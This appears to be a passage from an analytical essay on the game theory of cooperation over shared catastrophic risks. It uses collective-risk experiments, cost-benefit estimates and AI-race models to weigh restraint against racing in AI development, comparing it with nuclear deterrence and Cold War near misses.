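The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by what states must do to supply them. Three of his types match the earlier distinction between total effort, the weakest link and the single best effort. He adds mutual restraint, which he describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do".

Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples of how much the types differ. One country can build a satellite navigation system that the whole world uses, which makes it a single best effort. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the virus survives if one country fails to eliminate it. Slowing climate change takes the total effort of the larger emitters, so Monaco and Montenegro could do nothing and hardly affect the result.

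Nuclear restraint is a form of mutual restraint, since no state has to build anything to refrain from starting a nuclear war. It also has much in common with a weakest-link good, because one large war would be enough for a catastrophe. In the ten-state example, a single state that took a 10 per cent risk while the others took none would endanger the world about as much as ten states that each took a 1 per cent risk. Nuclear restraint is more manageable because only a few governments have the weapons.

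AI restraint is of the same type but probably harder to achieve. Companies have to hold back as well as governments, and more of both could have to if the computing power needed to build a dangerous system gets cheaper. Restraint is easier for now because few developers can build the most advanced systems, but that may not last.

Safety research depends mostly on the single best effort, but the protection it provides depends on the weakest link, because a published method of controlling AI systems protects people only if even the most careless developer uses it.

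Self-interest works quite differently across these types of goods. A large state may well fund research that benefits everyone, though Anomaly notes that even single-best-effort goods tend to get too little support, because each capable country would prefer that another pay. With weakest-link goods, states have a reason to help struggling countries. But a state's willingness to fund research is weak evidence that it will give up an advantage of its own.

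### Experiments with a shared loss

The derivation assumes that each state calculates its own interest and acts on it. People often cooperate more than this assumption predicts, and laboratory experiments give some idea of how much more.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put players into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

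Most groups missed the target, but in some versions that was not a mistake. If everyone paid a fair share of the €120, which was €20 each, every player would keep €20. If nobody paid, players would keep an average of €36 with a 10 per cent chance of loss, €20 with a 50 per cent chance, and €4 with a 90 per cent chance. Paying was clearly better only in the 90 per cent version, and even there only about half of the groups reached the target. A player could give less and hope that others would make up the difference, which was possible because three players giving the maximum could cover the whole €120.

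Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether it matters that people know where the danger begins. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and 10 at €1, which represented cheap and expensive ways of reducing emissions. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, everyone lost money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

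The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. In the simplest, the group needed 150 chips, and each student would lose €15 if it fell short. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was fixed, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel decided it after everyone had contributed. In the fourth, both the loss and the number of chips needed were uncertain.

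| What the students did not know | Average chips bought by a group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| The threshold | 77.2 | Loss certain in 9 groups, 93 per cent likely in the other |
| Both | 79.9 | Loss certain in 7 groups, 80 to 91 per cent likely in the others |

The four groups that still had a chance all lost the wheel spin, so every group that did not know the threshold suffered the loss.

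This happened because of what one more chip was worth. Suppose the students know they need 150 chips and each of the others has bought 15. A student who bought only 10 would save €5 but cause a loss of €15, so it pays to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coordination game. It resembles what others call a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint only if the others show it too.

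When the threshold is uncertain, no single chip determines whether disaster happens, but once a group has 100 chips, each further one cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 payment. A student who buys an expensive chip therefore spends €1 and gets back €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. The ten states face the same problem, and in both cases the shared benefit is ten times the private one.

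Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how the students negotiated. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the only two groups that failed did so because one member of each broke a pledge. When they were unsure of the threshold but knew the loss, they pledged about 158 chips per group and bought 77. They seem to have used their pledges to encourage others to buy chips.

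The result suggests that agreeing on how terrible a catastrophe would be may do little for cooperation unless governments also know which acts would cause it. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is certain and the stakes are high enough, fear of crossing it can replace an outside enforcer. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies the point to large emitters such as China and the United States, each of which would have reason to cut emissions if it knew its own cuts were necessary and trusted the others to make theirs.

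Cooperation can succeed even when the threshold is not known exactly. In a follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) set out a theory in which cooperation succeeds if the uncertainty is below a certain size and fails if it is above it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of experiments of this kind, people also cooperate more when they know there is a threshold somewhere than when there is none.

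Neither nuclear weapons nor AI has a threshold as clear as 150 chips. Nobody knows how many warheads on alert are too many, or how capable an AI system would have to be to escape control. The uncertainty seems much greater for AI, since experts still disagree about whether the central danger is real. Research that located these thresholds more precisely could help even if it produced no new safety method, because it would show each government that its own restraint mattered.

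### What students can show about states

The experimenters gave different rules to groups drawn from the same student population, and the groups behaved very differently. This is good evidence that uncertainty about the threshold caused the collapse, and that it can happen even when people are not greedy or stupid. The students could communicate, and their answers to Barrett and Dannenberg's questionnaire suggested that they understood the game. Attitudes to risk did not explain the results either, since cautious students acted much like the rest.

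How often states would fail is much less clear. The students had a few euros at stake, were equally rich, and answered to no voters, generals or companies. They also knew the odds, which no government does. In Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski warns that dismissing such experiments could be a huge mistake, and he is convinced that they capture the basic interaction at climate talks. He seems right about the incentives, but that doesn't justify treating the failure of half the groups as a forecast.

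Some of the differences should make the problem harder for states. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a later rerun of Milinski's game in which players started with between €20 and €60, and these unequal sums led to an unfair division of effort. States are far more unequal than the players were, and they constantly argue about fairness.

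Governments would surely take national survival more seriously than students take €15. This would make each state more careful, but in the ten-state example the private limit would still be ten times the shared limit. If V rises from 100 to 1,000, the private limit falls to 0.15 per cent and the shared limit to 0.015 per cent.

A more important difference is that states deal with each other for decades. Barrett (1999) writes that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the collective good. When states meet repeatedly, each can make its restraint conditional on the restraint of the others. A state that cheats while the other nine hold back gains about half a unit. If the nine respond by going ahead too, it ends up at 91.8. The threat is believable because each of the nine would otherwise go ahead anyway. But it works only if they can see the cheating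 and the first reckless step does not itself cause the catastrophe.

### Whether large states have reason enough to act alone

Real states are unequal, which gives some grounds for hope. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that some groups, which he called "privileged", contain a member that gains so much from a public good that it will supply the good even if nobody else helps. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position on AI safety. A great power might enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit, even to keep its technological lead, and still make other countries safer.

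Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, for the sake of its own citizens. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use these estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

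They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, cut the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies already put a monetary value on saving a life when they assess road safety rules. At the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year, because the benefit comes later than the cost, reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, which exceeds the cost of the measures even without counting future generations or foreigners.

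The assumptions about money are cautious, and with the figures Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold. The weakest part of the argument is the estimated reduction in risk, which is not based on measurement. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and accept, as many people would, that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

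Their budget also includes little for nuclear weapons and AI. They itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which up to $10 billion is for nuclear risk and up to $10 billion is for AI. Nearly all the rest would go on defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. A government can buy these without giving up any advantage over a rival. Taking missiles off high alert, which is also on the list, costs little money, but many generals would object.

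In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks at AI alone. He starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's national income per person. He also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

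His main example assumes a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI at the end of a decade. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, and counting only people now alive, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which would bring the risk down to 0.67 per cent.

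Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent of them, the best amount was nothing, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones's runs with no spending matter a great deal for states that act separately, because he treats society as a single decision-maker, whereas a government can spend money at home and still face danger from systems that others build. He notes that if the share of the risk that spending can remove falls from a half to a tenth, with everything else unchanged, the best amount to spend drops to zero. A country with many leading AI developers may be able to reduce a large part of the danger. A country with none could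 conclude from the same selfish calculation that it should do nothing, even though its people are just as likely to die.

Taking very large risks can also be in a state's self-interest. Jones (2025), in lecture slides from November, considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone at the outset. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less. It rises back to 25 per cent if the AI would also halve death rates, because people care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. An entirely selfish government that believed such forecasts could therefore calculate its own interests correctly and still put everyone else's lives at risk.

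These arguments give large states good reason to do much more than nothing, especially in funding research, but they close only part of the gap. The measures that Shulman and Thornley propose would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, but the American calculation counts only one in 27 of them. They give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

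The arguments also justify spending on safety better than they justify restraint. In Jones's model, the money for safety comes out of consumption. Gilson (2026), writing about the research for Stanford's business school, describes it as money diverted from the AI race, which is a different kind of sacrifice for a government that thinks its security depends on that race. In the ten-state example, a state has a selfish reason to give up a step that carries a 2 per cent risk, but not one that carries a 1 per cent risk. Being large does not change that unless the state also has more to lose relative to what it would gain. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting alone may set off further racing, which could cancel some of the good they do.

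## When racing stops serving a state's own interest

In the ten-state example, a risky step was worth the same to a state whether or not a rival took one first. But governments in a technology race usually expect most of the benefit to go to the winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to move too fast into impatience for the benefits, externalities, and the contest for the prize. The contest can push a state past its private limit on risk, because a rival may win the prize if it holds back. But the state also risks its own survival, and racing can stop serving its interest if the possible loss is large enough compared with the prize.

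### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI works as intended with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise causes a disaster.

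A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

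s = µ/(en).

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster, so the team behind loses nothing by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With two teams and µ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the overall chance of disaster is two-thirds.

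The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster in four cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model. So does a higher µ, because capability then matters more and cutting corners helps less. Additional teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win against many others.

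Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that total ignorance is the safest condition and that knowledge of rivals can make things worse. In the last row, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. But it lowers the chance from 56 to 42 per cent when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. The model is therefore a poor argument for secrecy in general. It better supports their other suggestions, building trust between rivals and encouraging teams to merge.

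These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody knows the value of µ for AI.

### Uncertain races

The team that is ahead does not always win, and a losing team can also cause an accident. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model to allow for both possibilities.

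They added a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how reliably better performance wins the race. Performance means capability minus safety. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10, and 99 per cent when it is 50. If decisiveness is unlimited, the leader always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it doesn't take the risk. Danger generally rises with decisiveness. Knowing each other's capabilities can make rivals more careful or less. If they discover that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to gamble, but if they discover that they are close, they may cut safety drastically. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge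 until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

The earlier warning about information therefore applies only to races where the path to the finish is fairly clear. It is hard to say whether AI is such a race. Small leads will matter a lot if more computing power reliably produces more capable systems. But if superintelligence requires ideas nobody has had yet, luck will matter more and openness is probably safer.

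Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of these effects in nuclear history. American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on fission at a time when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government was soon spending heavily to beat Germany. It went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown was improbable. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

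Their account of the missile race is less convincing. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles in the late 1950s but hid the real number, and the United States built quickly because it thought it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States discovered its mistake that year, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up, because it came after the United States knew it was ahead.

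The race is more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, as with other public goods. Suppose neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Each state then chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would have chosen total safety in that case.

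In a summary written for a wider audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### A choice between racing and pausing

In both of these models, states choose from a continuous range of safety levels. Governments often face a cruder choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, let two states either race to superintelligence or pause development to make it as safe as possible. The result depends on four quantities:

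- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technical uncertainty, σ, is described as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

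A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and still wins has none.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. Both states pause, whatever the other does, if catastrophe seems harmful enough, and both race if the harm seems small. Between these extremes, the states often face a trust game, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The fourth outcome can occur only when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the other state races because it has little chance otherwise.

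For two equally capable states, the formulas in the preprint's appendix give these ranges:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race | Trust game | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

A smaller prize and a less predictable race both make restraint easier. Consider a case with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, in which one state would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The state behind can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. It races, and the leader still does better by pausing. The chance of catastrophe is then about 5 per cent (15 per cent of 33 per cent).

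A cost above 1 is a smaller departure from the 2013 model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Both models depend on the size of the prize relative to the distance between winning and catastrophe. If the prize W is 1 and the cost C is 3, the prize is a quarter of that distance, equivalent to an enmity of 0.25 in the older model. The either-or choice is the more important change because it allows a joint pause and a joint race to be stable at the same time.

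### A simplified example with two equal states

A simpler version of the preprint's model shows how the prize and the shared loss interact. Two equally capable states each get 1 for a safe win, 0 for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and any race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Real contests are less certain than these assumptions imply.

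If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that abandons the joint pause wins for certain, but it takes the 15 per cent risk, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15C. The pause holds only if

0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C, which means that C must be more than about 2.33.

If both states race, each has an even chance of winning and shares the risk, so each has an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses while its rival races always loses the contest and still shares the risk, so its expected payoff is −0.15C.

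| | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 3, rival pauses | C = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| This state races | 0.70 | 0.275 | 0.40 | −0.025 |

At C = 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause (0.50 each) to a joint race (0.275 each). At C = 3, they face a trust game. Each prefers to pause if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.40) and to race if its rival races (−0.025 against −0.45). Joint racing therefore remains stable, even though each state expects a worse result from it than from losing safely.

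C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe loss, compared with what the winner gains over the loser. A government that expected to remain independent after a rival's victory would probably put C well above 2.33, because it is unlikely to value supremacy almost half as much as national survival. A government that expected conquest or permanent tyranny might see little difference between losing and catastrophe, which would put C close to zero. Two governments could therefore agree about the dangers of AI and still make different choices because they disagree about what life would be like if the other won.

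Nuclear rivals whose forces could survive a first strike gain very little by striking first. If the winner's advantage in the example were zero, both states would get 1 from a joint pause and neither could get more than 0.85 by racing, so each would hold back even if C were zero. Retaliation deters partly by removing the advantage of striking first, but it is not clear that anything would remove the advantage of winning an AI race.

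### Whether a larger shared loss stops a race

The example only partly supports the idea that a terrible enough danger would make both states stop. When the rival races, racing beats pausing by 0.425 whether C is 3 or 3,000, because the state bears the same 15 per cent risk whether it races or pauses.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental tasks people can. The winner takes almost everything, and a disaster hurts both sides. The loss from a disaster appears in each side's payoff whether it waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan concludes that a larger shared loss widens what he calls the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He also doubts that smaller AI disasters would serve as a warning, since the prize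 would still be there.

In the RAND publication *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result from similar assumptions. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one-half. Accelerating against a normal-paced rival gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that cumulative risks could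 create conditions for cooperation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise see a trust problem and argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

Tan and Abraham and colleagues at RAND agree that a country will accelerate if it expects its rival to. They differ mainly in that Tan starts with a race already under way and assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, while Abraham and colleagues start before either side has chosen whether to accelerate. They therefore disagree largely about what each government expects the other to do, which can't be determined from the size of the shared loss alone.

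The larger the shared loss, the less trust restraint requires. In the two-state example with C = 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81 per cent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 27 per cent at C = 10 and 3 per cent at C = 100. Recognising survival as a shared good does not rule out a joint race, but it can make a moderately believable promise of restraint sufficient where no promise would otherwise have been believable enough.

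The cancellation also depends on the assumption that one state's restraint does not reduce the danger if the other races. Suppose two racing states cut more corners than one, so that the risk is 25 per cent when both race and 15 per cent when only one does. If its rival races, a state gets 0.375 − 0.25C by racing and −0.15C by pausing, so it should pause if C is above 3.75, even though it will lose the contest. Pausing also reduces the danger in Roussel and colleagues' full model, but there it does so because a pausing state sometimes wins, and when it does, nobody loses control of the system.

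Reducing the prize for winning would also weaken the incentive to race. Tan proposes that the winner share its gains, and also that whoever deploys an unsafe system face heavy liability. Sharing the gains is more promising for rival states, if they could make the promise binding, because no court could collect damages after an extinction.

The incentive to race also depends on how soon countries expect AGI. In a version of the RAND model with repeated rounds, countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, and steady development can bring more of these benefits than racing. When AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, the net temptation to accelerate has only a ninth as much weight, relative to these interim benefits, as when the chance is one in two. Restraint may therefore be easier to arrange while AGI still seems far off, although governments are least likely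 to think it urgent then.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The figure of 15 per cent has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues chose it partly in light of the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Both surveys covered AI in general, not the extra danger from a race. For a joint pause to hold in the two-state example, C must exceed 9 if the risk from racing is 5 per cent and 49 if it is 1 per cent, while a C of 0.67 is enough if the risk is 30 per cent.

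The preprint may also overstate the benefits of pausing. In its model, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, even after a joint pause, which removes all risk. The formula for technical uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict and never allows both states to fail. If a joint pause in the two-state example still carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, C would have to exceed 8 for the pause to hold. The model also assigns no value to a permanent ban, under which neither state would win anything.

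Two of the preprint's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The preprint lists this affiliation. Anyone can check its algebra, so the affiliation matters more for judgements that algebra can't check, such as the 15 per cent figure and the claim that governments increasingly fear loss of control.

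All the two-state models treat each country as a single decision-maker. This is a serious omission for AI, because companies build the leading systems. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can direct these companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

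If that risk is low enough, racing is stable but a joint slowdown is not. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high levels only keeping pace is stable. In this model, unlike in Tan's, a large enough shared danger stops the race. One likely reason is that a firm that slows down still earns money and can speed up again if its rival does, whereas Tan's loser has almost nothing left. How much a country would lose by coming second is therefore one of the most important facts to establish about an AI race, but current answers are mostly opinion.

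Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The warning that information makes races more dangerous applies to a single contest, where seeing a close rival may tempt a team to cut corners. When a contest continues for years, openness makes conditional restraint possible, as it did among the ten states. The states in the preprint choose only once and never find out whether the other cheated, so the preprint cannot show whether a pause would last if one state suspected the other of cheating. Governments would need some way to verify compliance.

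Finally, the models depend on the cost that governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, and point to scientists' open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the safety institutes governments later set up. Most of this evidence comes from scientists, voters and official statements, and may not predict what leaders would do if they thought victory was close. President Trump's dismissal of warnings about loss of control suggests the trend is not uniform.

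The preprint also assumes that both states perceive the same cost of catastrophe, C, and a difference between them could undo the pause. Suppose one government in the two-state example puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 100. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. If the other government understands this, it does better by racing too, however much it fears the catastrophe.

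## The case that competition protects humanity, and the replies

Many strategists credit rivalry with keeping humanity alive, although it is a source of danger in race models. Defenders of nuclear deterrence argue that great powers behave carefully when neither could survive a war. Defenders of a technological lead argue that the world is safer when the more careful country stays ahead. These views are hard to combine, because deterrence relies on neither side being able to win, and a large enough lead would let one side win.

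### Why mutual vulnerability could make states careful

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear deterrence makes war less likely. He thought that wars often begin because leaders miscalculate, expecting to win with losses they can bear. Before nuclear weapons, predicting those losses meant guessing at the quality of armies, the loyalty of allies and the length of the war. A leader facing a nuclear power needs to know only that a few of its warheads might survive a first strike and reach their targets. Misjudging the number hardly matters, since even a few would do more damage than any conquest could justify. Waltz also expected arms races to become pointless once each side could retaliate, and he was willing to see more countries get the bomb as long as it spread slowly.

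Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why some nuclear forces frighten a rival less than others. A missile submarine hidden at sea could retaliate after an attack, but its missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy the other side's silos. Two rivals could therefore both be safer if each had such submarines. Missile defences have the opposite effect, because a state that could block retaliation would be freer to strike first. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that military victory became impossible once neither superpower could protect its own people. He expected such rivals to avoid war, have few crises and leave the existing order mostly alone.

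Deterrence theory doesn't require anyone to believe that a leader would calmly choose national suicide, because a crisis can get out of hand, and fear of this makes leaders back off early. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of threat one that leaves something to chance. It makes deterrence more believable, but it also means that deterrence depends on a real risk of the war it is supposed to prevent, and that risk has to be large enough to frighten leaders but small enough that the war never happens.

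The record since 1945 fits the theory fairly well. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, although they confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba and armed opposite sides in wars on several continents. The great powers had fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept the fighting to a small area.

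### The near misses of 1962 and 1983

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had lost contact with Moscow. One officer on board later said that the captain thought war might have started and told his men to prepare the torpedo, but that Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Other witnesses disputed parts of this account. The same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another without Moscow's permission.

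On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Six weeks later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

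Waltz's supporters can claim the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened and gave ground, with Kennedy secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. But their fear restrained only the decisions that reached them. Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that large military organisations have accidents for ordinary reasons, such as faulty equipment and rigid routines, whatever their leaders want. Nuclear danger may well have made Arkhipov and Petrov cautious too, but it is hard to be confident that every officer in their positions would have done the same.

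### How much eighty years of peace can prove

If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. This treats every year as equally dangerous, which is certainly false, but it gives a rough idea of what we can infer from the record.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one | Chance of a further century without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
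| 0.5% | 67% | 61% |
| 1% | 45% | 37% |
| 2% | 20% | 13% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against the most pessimistic views. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, and he was wrong. The record is much less help in choosing between an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Weighing both figures by those odds still gives a 27 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next century.

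Even this may overstate the case for deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union could not destroy each other in 1945, and most people would date mutual vulnerability from around the 1960s. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of those sixty years being peaceful is 55 per cent.

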